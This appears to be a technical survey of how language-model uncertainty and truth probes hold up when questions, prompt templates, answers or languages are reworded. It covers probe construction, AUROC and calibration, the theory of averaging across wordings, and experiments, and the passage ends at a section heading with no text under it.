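# Paraphrase and prompt-template sensitivity of uncertainty probes in language models

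## What an uncertainty probe reads and what counts as rewording

An uncertainty probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate how likely the model is to answer a question correctly or consistently. Its main advantage is that it needs only one pass through the question, whereas methods that compare several sampled answers typically need five to ten. But the score is of little use if it depends on the question's wording.

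PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, includes "What is George Rankin's occupation?" One user might type that question, while another types "What line of work is George Rankin in?" A third might type the original after the developer has changed the instruction above it from "Answer the question with minimal words" to "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question". All three prompts ask for the same fact, so a stable probe would give them nearly the same score. It is worrying if the score changes when the model's answer doesn't. But if the new wording changes the answer from "politician" to "soldier", the model's chance of being right has changed, and a good probe's score should reflect that.

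### How researchers build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a question of twenty tokens yields 640 vectors. Whoever builds the probe must choose a layer and a token position. Such models process text from left to right, so a hidden state depends only on the text up to that token. The state at the question's last token therefore depends on an instruction placed before the question, but not on one placed after it.

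Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, give a clear recipe. They run the model on thousands of trivia questions and store the hidden state at the final token of each. They then let the model answer, compare its answers with the answer key, and label each stored state 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). Next comes the fitting. The usual choice is logistic regression, which finds a weight vector *w* and an offset *b* such that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) comes as close as possible to the labels, where *h* is the hidden state and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use something simpler still. They average the states of the correctly answered questions, average those of the incorrectly answered ones, and take the difference between the two averages as *w*. The score of a new question is its distance along that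 direction from the midpoint μ:

score(*h*) = (*h* − μ)·*w* / ‖*w*‖

To pick the layer, they set aside 10,000 questions and tried layers at regular intervals. Early layers did poorly, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end. Training on 2,560 questions gave the same performance as training on the full set of 48,540. Azaria and Mitchell instead trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, and they too left the language model unchanged.

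This procedure doesn't specify which features the classifier should use, so it will pick up any that correlate with correct answers in the training data, such as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that the length of a programming task alone predicts success better than chance, and subtracts the linear effect of length from the hidden states before fitting its probe. A paraphrase nearly always changes the length of a question, so it will also change the output of a probe that relies on length.

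### Three prediction targets

The word "confidence" covers at least three different quantities in this literature, and they respond differently to rewording.

A truth probe predicts whether a given statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and the same sentence with 34 in place of 1, and tested their classifier on whichever topic they had left out of training. Each label records whether the statement is factually true, so the model does not have to answer anything. A paraphrase of a true statement is still true, so any change in a truth probe's score between the two is error.

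The second quantity is P(IK), "the probability that I know", which is the chance that the model will answer a given question correctly, estimated before it answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They also retrained the whole model together with the classifier, so theirs was not a probe in the strict sense. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, trained a probe on hidden states alone and used a label that took less compute to produce, which was whether the model's most likely answer was correct.

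P(IK) does not always measure knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random. A probe may also learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether this model can answer it. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two models trained on different data, and each model's P(IK) was only about six points higher on the questions that it alone got right.

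Third, a probe can predict whether the model's answers will agree with one another. The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) use one hidden state to predict whether ten sampled answers would have many different meanings or only a few. Training them requires no answer key, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times counts as certain.

These quantities overlap, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes on the same model's hidden states, one for the correct option and one for the option the model picks, and finds that the two signals diverge. Terminology also varies between papers. Kadavath and colleagues use "P(True)" for the probability a model gives when a prompt asks it to judge a proposed answer, while Mahaut and colleagues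 use it for any estimate that a statement is true, including a truth probe's output.

### Before the answer or after it

Researchers usually take the reading at the last token of the question, before the model has generated anything, or at the last token of the answer. Kossen and colleagues do both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) takes it between those points, predicting correctness from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning.

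Probing at the early position takes less compute and lets a system decline before it writes anything. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, object that a probe there cannot take account of the answer given, so it cannot tell a right sampled answer from a wrong one to the same question. They found the strongest signal at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions with one Mistral model, a probe reached an AUROC (a measure of ranking explained below, where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.85 at those tokens, compared with 0.76 at the end of the question.

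A probe at the end of the question responds only to the prompt, while one at the end of the answer also responds to the answer's phrasing, which may change even when its meaning does not. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Asked which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a Llama model sometimes answered "Concave" and sometimes "Concave lens". A probe at the last answer token scored the first 1.00 and the second 0.07. The P(IK) probe, at the end of the question, gave both answers 0.90, but it also gave 0.90 when the model answered "Convex", which is wrong.

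### Kinds of rewording

A paraphrase rewords the question or statement but keeps its meaning. A template change leaves the question alone and rewords the fixed text around it, such as the instruction about minimal words above. A format change is a narrower kind of template change that alters layout, labels or the form of the answer, such as by putting letters before multiple-choice options. Translation puts the input into another language. *Say It Another Way* (2025) adds another common alteration, swapping the worked examples in many prompts, which changes the prompt's content as well as its wording.

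It is not always clear what counts as rewording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separates plain paraphrases from "toned" ones, which put the question in a requested tone while keeping its intent and assumptions. Instructions are harder to classify. "Answer briefly" and "answer in a complete sentence" request the same fact but lead to answers of different lengths, so a probe at the end of the answer reads a different kind of token. Xia and colleagues handle this by using ten similar instructions. Each begins with some version of "answer the question" or "provide an answer" and asks the model to be brief or to leave out explanations.

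### Checking that the meaning is the same

A study of rewording is reliable only if it has good evidence that the rewordings are equivalent. The probe will look less stable than it is if some rewordings change the question, and more stable than it is if the equivalence check admits only near-copies.

One common check for equivalence uses a language-inference model, a classifier that judges whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two texts count as equivalent when each entails the other. Mahaut and colleagues generated ten paraphrases per input with a language model and filtered them this way, which left about eight. A known weakness of the method is how it handles extra detail. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to 1,000 questions, for example "Charles Darwin."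 and a full sentence that also gives the year of publication. The average entailment score was 0.291 out of 1, because the short answer does not entail the date. Templates can also affect the scores. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports that wrapping answers in a "Question: ... Answer: ..." frame lowered the entailment scores even of nearly identical answers. The check is also hard to apply to questions, because a question is neither true nor false and entailment between two questions has no obvious definition.

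Other studies use a language model as the judge. The judge prompt in *Same Question, Different Answers* asks whether two questions are interchangeable and carry the same assumptions. Such detail seems necessary, because *SPARTA* (2025), a study of adversarial paraphrases, found "same meaning" too broad a standard for a judge model to apply reliably, and added a stricter prompt and extra filters. The deeper problem is that judge models share the weakness being studied. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that their verdicts shift when their instructions are reworded. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared both automatic methods with a person's grouping of answers by meaning, and neither matched it completely.

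The remaining option is human review, which is slow, so researchers mostly apply it to samples. Mahaut and colleagues inspected 100 of their translations. Xia and colleagues had two people re-judge 200 of their judge model's decisions on whether an answer was correct, and the two agreed on 93 percent. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* asked its three annotators a more specific question, whether two prompts require the same task. Even careful readers can miss changes in meaning, though. One sample paraphrase from Mahaut and colleagues asks "In what metropolis did Louis Renault make his appearance?" where the original asked for the city of his birth. The question is recognisably the same, but "metropolis" rules out a small town and "appearance" need not mean birth. Odd phrasing may also make a question harder for the model even when a person would consider the meaning identical.

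### Measuring quality and measuring movement

The standard measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a P(IK) probe, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model answers correctly scores higher than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

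Some studies report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead. Precision is the share of questions above a threshold that the model answers correctly, recall is the share of all correctly answered questions that lie above it, and the curve plots the two as the threshold moves. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, so the baseline varies between datasets and models. In the work of Mahaut and colleagues, that share is one half for true and false statements but between 11 and 27 percent for PopQA questions, depending on the model. An AUPRC of 0.5 is thus no better than guessing on the first task but well above it on the second. A rewording that lowers the model's accuracy also lowers the baseline, regardless of how well the probe works.

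A probe is well calibrated if its scores match the actual rates of correct answers, so that about 70 percent of the questions it scores around 0.7 have correct answers. Expected calibration error groups questions into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its fraction of correct answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25.

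All of these metrics describe a whole set of questions, so none shows how the score of a single question changes. Suppose a paraphrase causes two questions, both of which the model answers correctly, to swap scores, so that one falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and the other rises from 0.4 to 0.9. AUROC, AUPRC and calibration do not change. Detecting the swap requires measuring the item-level shift, for example as the standard deviation of each question's scores across its wordings. Xia and colleagues compute this standard deviation using only the wordings that produced the same answer as the default instruction, average it over all questions, and subtract the average from 1.

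The shift matters because systems act on thresholds. A chatbot may decline to answer when the score falls below 0.5, and a monitor may raise an alarm at the same point. Xia and colleagues report the scores for a trivia question about the element with the symbol Ti, which a large Mistral model answered in the same way under all ten instructions. The question's P(IK) score ranged from 0.42 to 0.76. With a threshold of 0.5, the chatbot would answer under eight of the instructions and decline under the other two. This question still gets 0.89 on their robustness scale, where 1 means the score doesn't change. An average shift of that size wouldn't change the decision on questions that score near 0 or 1, so the effect on a real system depends on how many of its questions score close to the threshold.

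## Theory: how wording enters a probe's score and what averaging can remove

A few lines of algebra describe how a new wording changes a linear probe's score. The algebra rests on assumptions that a real model may not satisfy. Numbers not attributed to a named study are invented examples.

The logistic-regression probe of the previous section first computes a raw score:

*s* = *w*·*h* + *b*

Its squeezing function then gives the probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A raw score of 0 gives 0.5, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. If a rewording moves the hidden state from *h* to *h* + *d*, the raw score becomes *s* + *w*·*d*, so only the part of *d* along *w* changes the score. A rewording can change thousands of the numbers in *h* without affecting the score, while a much smaller change along *w* can change it a lot. The same is true of the difference-of-averages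 probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, though its score is not in log-odds. In the nonlinear probe of Azaria and Mitchell, the effect of *d* also depends on *h*.

How much a shift changes the probability depends on the starting raw score. A shift of −0.8 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.55 when the raw score starts at 1.0, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when it starts at 4.0. Shifts of this size are plausible, since the titanium question that Xia and colleagues gave a Mistral model had scores from 0.42 to 0.76, a range of about 1.5 in log-odds.

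Prompt length can enter the score through *w*. If longer prompts push the hidden state in a consistent direction, and that direction helps predict the training labels, *w* will have a component along it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports an AUROC of 0.66 for prompt length alone and 0.88 for the probe.

### Question, template and remainder

Suppose a researcher puts every question into each of several templates. The raw score of question *q* under template *t* splits into four parts:

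*s*(*q*, *t*) = *m* + *a*(*q*) + *c*(*t*) + *r*(*q*, *t*)

Here *m* is the average score over all questions and templates, *a*(*q*) is how far the question's average lies from *m*, *c*(*t*) is an offset common to all questions under that template, and *r*(*q*, *t*) is the remainder for that pair. Suppose three questions score 3.0, 1.0 and −1.0 under one template and 2.0, 0.8 and −2.2 under another. The changes are −1.0, −0.2 and −1.2. Their mean, −0.8, is the difference between the two offsets, and the departures from that mean (−0.2, +0.6 and −0.4) are the differences in the remainders.

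This split is always possible because *r* absorbs whatever the other terms miss, so the assumptions are about how the terms behave. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses the same kind of model for scores given by language-model judges and lists its assumptions: interchangeable prompt variants, additive effects, and random effects that are independent and average to zero. The zero average is doubtful for a probe trained on a single template. Its *w* and *b* are fitted to that template, so the offsets of other templates may all lie on the same side of that template's offset.

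Paraphrases fit the scheme less neatly than templates do because each question gets its own rewording. If the paraphrases share a style, such as all being longer than the originals, they can have a common offset. Otherwise, the whole effect is part of the remainder.

Some indirect evidence suggests that hidden states behave additively. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that terms for the task, the current token and the upcoming prediction together explained 92 to 97 percent of the variance in hidden states. That experiment did not vary the wording of questions, and the remaining 3 to 8 percent could lie mostly along *w*. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) altered prompts to target six properties and found that one shared direction dominated the average changes in activations. It interprets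 this direction as a general sign of a modified prompt. A template offset would look similar in the hidden state, but it would affect the score only if that direction overlapped with *w*.

Measuring how much the offset varies requires several prompts. Repeated readings don't help, because a probe at the end of the question gives the same score every time for the same prompt. More questions don't help either, because Messing's formula for the variance of an average score divides the prompt term only by the number of prompts. That term is as large with 10,000 questions under one template as with ten. A few templates still give an imprecise estimate. In a simulated grading exercise with four prompts, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) estimated the variance of the prompt offsets at 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten checked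 paraphrases.

### A common offset changes thresholds but not ranking

In the simplest case, the remainder is zero and a new template lowers every raw score by 0.8. The ranking of the questions stays the same, so AUROC does not change.

Calibration does suffer. Questions that used to score 0.73 now score 0.55, even if the model answers 73 percent of them correctly. A chatbot that declines questions scoring below 0.5 will now decline every question that originally scored between 0.50 and 0.69. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of AUROC in medicine because AUROC measures how a score would perform after ideal calibration, whereas a clinic has to act on the score it gets.

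Changing *b* is enough to correct a pure offset. *Zero-Complement Extrapolation* (2026) states that in logistic models, adding a fixed vector to all the inputs changes the correct intercept by minus that vector's dot product with the weights. A developer could therefore label the model's answers to some questions under the new template and re-estimate *b* alone. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, caution that such a correction guarantees only that the average score matches the overall share of correct answers. The correction restores full calibration here because the example assumes a zero remainder and unchanged accuracy. If the new template makes the model worse at answering, part of the drop in scores is justified and should stay.

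### Ranking can hold while individual scores move

The remainder shifts the scores of different questions by different amounts, which can also leave AUROC unchanged. Suppose a model knows the answers to three questions and not to three others. Under the original wording, the known questions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the unknown ones 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. After rewording, the known questions score 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, and the unknown ones 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, in the same order. Every known question still scores above every unknown one, so AUROC is 1 both times. But a threshold of 0.65 accepts all three known questions under the original wording and only two after rewording.

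In this example, the rewording narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.3 to 0.1 without closing it. With real probes the two groups' scores usually overlap, so a rewording will push some pairs into the wrong order and others into the right one, and AUROC reflects only the net result. The Brier score does change in this example, from 0.07 to 0.10, but it does not identify which questions' scores changed.

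### Mixing templates

An offset that doesn't affect the ranking within one template can make the ranking worse when a test set contains several templates. AUROC then also compares known questions under one template with unknown questions under another, and the difference between the templates' offsets changes the score gaps being compared.

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives the extreme case. There are *K* groups of equal size, each half positive, and the score ranks perfectly within each group but has offsets so large that the groups' scores do not overlap. A random positive and a random negative come from the same group with probability 1/*K*, and the positive then always scores higher. When they come from different groups, the offsets determine the order, and the positive scores higher half the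 time. The pooled AUROC is therefore 1/2 + 1/(2*K*), or 0.75 for two groups and 0.55 for ten.

Moderate offsets reduce AUROC much less. Suppose the raw scores of known and unknown questions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1.5 apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.86 within each template. Pooling two templates whose offsets differ by 0.8 lowers it only to 0.84. The same offset would lower the probe's probability for a question from 0.73 to 0.55, so pooled AUROC is a poor guide to how far individual scores move.

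Mixing can also change which method looks better. Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalysed 11,019 stored answers from Stable LM 2 12B, with 35 uncertainty scores for each answer. They grouped the answers by task rather than by template, using four question-answering and reasoning tasks. In 66 comparisons on held-out data, one score beat another on all four tasks yet lost on some mixture of them. Giving each score the same distribution in every task removed all 66 reversals. They warn that this alignment can also discard useful information, since a group may have lower scores because the model makes more mistakes there.

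A developer who keeps one template needs the AUROC within that template. A developer who applies a single threshold to prompts from many customers, each with their own instructions, also needs the pooled AUROC.

### How much averaging removes

Averaging over several wordings of a question is the obvious remedy for the remainder. Assume that the model's true chance of answering correctly is the same under all *K* wordings, and call the gap between the raw score and the true log-odds the error. Assume also that each error has mean zero and standard deviation σ (no longer the squeezing function of the previous section), and that the errors of any two wordings of one question have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error adds up *K* variances and *K*(*K* − 1) covariances and divides by *K*²:

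[*K*σ² + *K*(*K* − 1)ρσ²] / *K*² = σ²(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) / *K*

*Hear Both Sides* (2026) derives the same formula for groups of debating AI agents and notes that ρ can stand for the average correlation when the correlation differs between pairs. With σ = 0.8, ρ = 0.3 and *K* = 5, averaging reduces the variance from 0.64 to 0.28 and the standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.53. For a question with a true log-odds of 1.0, this narrows the range of probabilities within one standard deviation from 0.55–0.86 to 0.62–0.82.

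The table shows the standard deviation of the averaged error for other values, still with σ = 0.8.

| Number of wordings | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

As *K* grows, the standard deviation approaches σ√ρ, which is 0.44 for ρ = 0.3. At that correlation, averaging five wordings reduces variance only as much as averaging 2.3 independent ones, and no number of wordings can reduce it more than 1/ρ, or 3.3, independent ones would. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies this to judge models and finds that nine of them, with an average error correlation of about 0.39, are equivalent to about two independent votes.

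The floor comes from errors that all wordings of a question share. In the example, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.44 and the wording-specific part 0.67, and averaging shrinks only the wording-specific part. A probe might, for instance, give low scores to any question with an unusual name, and every paraphrase will keep the name. Comparing wordings cannot reveal such an error because it affects them all equally, so a probe's scores can be stable across wordings and still be wrong.

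Averaging also doesn't remove bias that affects all questions. Kishore gave the simulated judges a preference for longer answers that added 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. The bias remained after averaging over four prompts and three models, and none of the usual measures of reliability and agreement revealed it.

Averaging can make a good score worse. Suppose a probe has no bias on its training template but scores 0.8 too low on four others. The average of all five is 0.64 too low, so keeping the original template would have been better. If every question goes through the same five templates, the offset is the same for every question, and re-estimating *b* removes it. If each question gets its own random selection of templates, the offsets differ between questions and add noise to the ranking. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) found a related problem in *How Can We Know What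 Language Models Know?* when they combined prompts to get facts out of BERT, an early language model. Using two or three of the best prompts mined from Wikipedia usually worked best, and adding weaker ones did not always help. They measured the accuracy of the model's answers, not the quality of a probe.

### Averaging states, raw scores or probabilities

For a linear probe, averaging the hidden states first gives exactly the same result as averaging the raw scores:

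*w*·(*h*₁ + … + *h*ₖ)/*K* + *b* = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ)/*K*

This requires the same probe, layer and type of token position for every wording. It saves almost no compute because the model still has to process all *K* prompts, which removes part of the probe's compute advantage over sampling.

Averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging raw scores, because the conversion from raw score to probability is nonlinear. Raw scores of 0.2 and 4.0 correspond to probabilities of 0.55 and 0.98. The average raw score, 2.1, converts to 0.89, while the average probability is 0.77. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept the question if raw scores are averaged and reject it if probabilities are. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves that with two wordings, the methods always agree at a threshold of 0.5. With three wordings, they may disagree. Probabilities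 of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2 average to 0.46, but averaging their raw scores (log-odds) and converting back gives 0.65.

The right way to average depends on why the scores differ. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging probabilities is exact when the scores belong to alternative readings, only one of which applies, as when a question about "Cambridge" could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. Averaging log-odds is exact when the scores repeat the same evidence. True paraphrases are closer to this second case, but the theory does not cover scores that repeat the same evidence with different random errors. If those errors are roughly symmetric in the raw score, as the variance formula suggests, averaging raw scores is the natural choice. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), averaging raw scores gave higher accuracy than averaging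 probabilities at every ensemble size from two to eight, but the ensembles combined different models rather than different wordings.

Neither averaging probabilities nor averaging log-odds guarantees a calibrated score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two calibrated scores, each of which is always 0.25 or 0.75. The outcome never happens when both are 0.25 and always happens when both are 0.75. In these cases either kind of average is still 0.25 or 0.75, so the combined score is underconfident. The remedy is to calibrate the averaged score on labelled questions asked with the same set of wordings.

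## Experiments that reword the input and keep the probe fixed

The simplest way to test a probe's stability is to train it on one wording of each input and apply it, unchanged, to paraphrases. In an early systematic test of this kind, Mahaut and colleagues (2024) found that a probe's overall performance is about the same on any random set of paraphrases, but that its score for a single fact can depend heavily on the phrasing. Later studies extended the test to other languages and to reworded answers, and mostly found that the ranking remains stable. One 2026 experiment, on models fine-tuned to give incorrect answers, reports a near-total failure, but its design leaves the cause unclear.

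### Paraphrased statements and questions

Mahaut and colleagues trained two probes on each of eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 47 billion parameters. They trained the truth probe on about 54,000 statements built from T-REx, a collection of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Half of the statements were true, and the other half had a wrong ending of the right type, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China". They trained the P(IK) probe on about 11,000 PopQA questions. They used another 13,600 statements and 2,800 questions for testing.

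A Mixtral model then wrote ten paraphrases of each test input, with instructions not to add or omit details. For example, "The Munsters was originally aired on Bravo network" became "Bravo network was the first to air The Munsters". About eight paraphrases per input passed the entailment check. The researchers used these to build ten test sets, each with one randomly chosen paraphrase of every input, and computed AUPRC on each set without retraining the probes.

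AUPRC hardly differed between the ten paraphrased sets. The P(IK) probe varied most, with a standard deviation of up to 3 percentage points (on Mistral 7B). Mahaut and colleagues conclude that the probes are robust to paraphrasing, but the small standard deviation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. All ten sets are random draws from the same pool, so they would give similar results even if the paraphrases as a group were much harder for the probe than the original wording. Measuring the effect of paraphrasing itself requires comparing the paraphrased sets with the originals, which the standard deviation between sets does not do.

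The P(IK) result is also harder to interpret because a paraphrase can change the model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* counts changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Mahaut and colleagues do not specify whether they had the models answer the paraphrased questions or kept the labels from the original questions. If they kept the original labels, their scoring would have penalized a probe for detecting a real change in the model's chance of answering correctly.

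The results for single facts are different. For each fact, the researchers computed the standard deviation of the truth probe's scores across all its paraphrases. In each model, many facts had almost no spread, while many others had a large one, up to 0.5 and in very few cases 0.7. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 is close to the maximum for eight paraphrases and means that about half of them scored near 0 and half near 1. A value of 0.7 is possible only when a fact has two paraphrases, one at each end of the scale. Falcon 7B Instruct had the least stable scores and Mistral 7B the most stable.

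AUPRC can be stable even though the scores are unstable, partly because ranking measures can hide item-level shifts and partly because of how the test sets were drawn. Suppose 1,000 of the statements are so unstable that each paraphrase is equally likely to score near 0 or near 1. Every random set will then contain about 500 badly scored statements, give or take 16, but which statements those are will vary from set to set. AUPRC will barely change, while a user who rephrases one of those 1,000 statements has an even chance of getting a completely different score.

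These item-level figures are for statements, and the study has no equivalent for questions. They do not apply to P(IK), where some of the spread may reflect real changes in the model's chance of answering correctly.

It is also unclear whether the changes in score come from the model or the probe. Mahaut and colleagues attribute them to the model, which in their view has not stored the fact in a form independent of its wording. But the T-REx statements have a rather uniform style ("Michie Mee is a actress by profession"), and a probe trained only on that style may have learned features that paraphrases remove. The model's representation of the fact could then be stable even when the probe's score changes. Retraining the probe on altered statements can help separate the two explanations.

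Another of their tests changed the facts as well as the phrasing. They converted PopQA questions into statements of the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]" and scored them with the truth probes from T-REx. AUPRC was between 0.59 and 0.81, 0.15 to 0.31 lower than on T-REx. Using new facts in an unfamiliar sentence form therefore reduced performance far more than switching from one set of paraphrases to another.

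### Translation

Translation replaces nearly every word, so it is a much stronger rewording than a paraphrase. Mahaut and colleagues machine-translated the T-REx statements into French and Polish and scored them with the probes they had trained on English. AUPRC ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 in French and from 0.61 to 0.91 in Polish, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The larger models generally had the highest scores.

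They also compared the scores of the same statements across languages. In Falcon 40B Instruct, the rank correlation with English was 0.92 for French and 0.87 for Polish. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.35. Even in the models with high correlations, a Friedman test, which checks whether scores tend to be higher in one language than in another, found significant differences. With thousands of statements, a small difference is enough for significance. Still, a common offset would explain both the nearly unchanged ranking and the consistent difference in level.

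Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, ran the corresponding test for answer correctness. They used the same questions in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese, training a linear probe in one language and applying it unchanged in the other five. The probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, at either the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer. The models answered the questions afresh in each language and a judge model labelled the answers, so the labels reflect any change in the model's chance of being right. The system prompt was also translated, so the experiment changes the template as well as the question.

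The table shows how a probe trained on French performed with Llama 3.1 8B on MKQA, a set of real search questions. ECE is expected calibration error, where 0 is best.

| Test language | Model accuracy | AUROC, end of question | ECE, end of question | AUROC, end of answer | ECE, end of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| English | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
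| Spanish | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Polish | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Russian | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Japanese | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

At the end of the question, where the probe reads P(IK), neither ranking nor calibration changes much between languages, although the ranking is mediocre even in French. At the end of the answer, the ranking is better in every language, but calibration gets much worse in Spanish and Japanese. The Spanish result is striking because Spanish is the closest relative of French in the set. The French probe ranks Spanish answers almost as well as a probe trained on Spanish (0.77 against 0.81), but its calibration error is 0.54, compared with 0.12. Because the model answered only 24 percent of the Spanish questions correctly, most of that error must come from scores that are too high. A developer who chose a threshold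 in French and kept it for Spanish would accept many wrong answers.

Kyriakou and colleagues attribute such calibration failures mainly to differences in the model's accuracy between languages. That could explain the result for Japanese, where accuracy is half of what it is in French, but not for Spanish, where accuracy is nearly the same, or Russian, where it is much lower and calibration remains good. An offset in the raw scores, specific to each pair of languages, would more easily explain the Spanish result. Such an offset would also be fairly simple to correct, because re-estimating *b* on some labelled Spanish answers would remove most of the error.

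Ranking can also fail. With Qwen3 8B, the French probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64 on Japanese answers, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on Japanese. The French probe's calibration error was a modest 0.16. In general, ranking got worse as the languages became less similar, but calibration did not follow this pattern.

The English-trained probes allow a rough comparison with the truth probes on French and Polish statements. At the end of the question, the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.65 in English, 0.63 in French and 0.69 in Polish. The Qwen probe had 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66 in the same order. So P(IK) also transfers to these two languages with little loss, but its AUROC was already low in English.

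In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) found evidence that part of the language effect is a shift common to all questions. One of their probes predicts whether a question rests on a false premise, as in "When did Google release ChatGPT?" In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the accuracy of an English-trained probe fell from 89 percent on English to 79 percent on Khmer, even at the layer where transfer worked best. The researchers then tried two corrections that leave the probe unchanged. Mean shifting computes the average hidden state in each language and adds the difference to every hidden state in the new language. For a linear probe, this has the same effect as changing *b*. Linear projection fits a matrix that maps the hidden states of the translated questions onto those of the originals. Both corrections improved transfer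 without needing labels in the new language, and projection closed most of the gap.

These corrections work because all the Khmer questions differ from the English ones in a similar way. A new prompt template may also shift all questions together, so the same approach might work there. Ordinary paraphrases differ from their originals in many unrelated ways, so a single correction can remove less of the difference.

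### Reworded answers

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reworded answers rather than questions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They gave the model a question with one of its answers and trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token to predict whether that answer was correct. The probe is close to a truth probe, since the model does not have to produce the answer itself.

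To check that the probe wasn't responding to style, they put every answer into five forms: the original, and the original preceded by "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," or "Simply put,". They ran the resulting 8,170 texts through Qwen2-7B and measured variance within a small subspace of the hidden states. The variance was 242.80 between versions of the same answer and 4,223.64 between correct and incorrect answers, about 17 times as much. Adding an opening phrase therefore moves the hidden state far less than making the answer wrong does, at least in the directions that matter to the probe. But the ratio somewhat overstates the probe's robustness to style, because the subspace is made of directions chosen for how strongly they vary with the correctness label.

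The wrappers are also about as mild as a rewording can be. They all come before the answer and leave it unchanged, so the last token, where the probe takes its reading, is the same word in all five versions. Changes at the end of an answer can matter much more, as in the "Concave lens" example from Xia and colleagues.

Cho and colleagues also trained a probe on original answers and tested it on reworded answers to new questions. AUROC was 0.998 on the training data and 0.926 on the test data. They interpret the 7-point difference as a sign that the probe uses some features specific to the wording. However, the test changes both the questions and the wording, and the new questions alone could account for the whole drop, since any probe does better on its own training data. In their main experiment, a probe on the same model reached 0.94 on unseen questions in the original wording, with a standard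 deviation of 0.02. The score on reworded answers is at most a point or two lower, which is within the noise.

### A direction that fails on paraphrases

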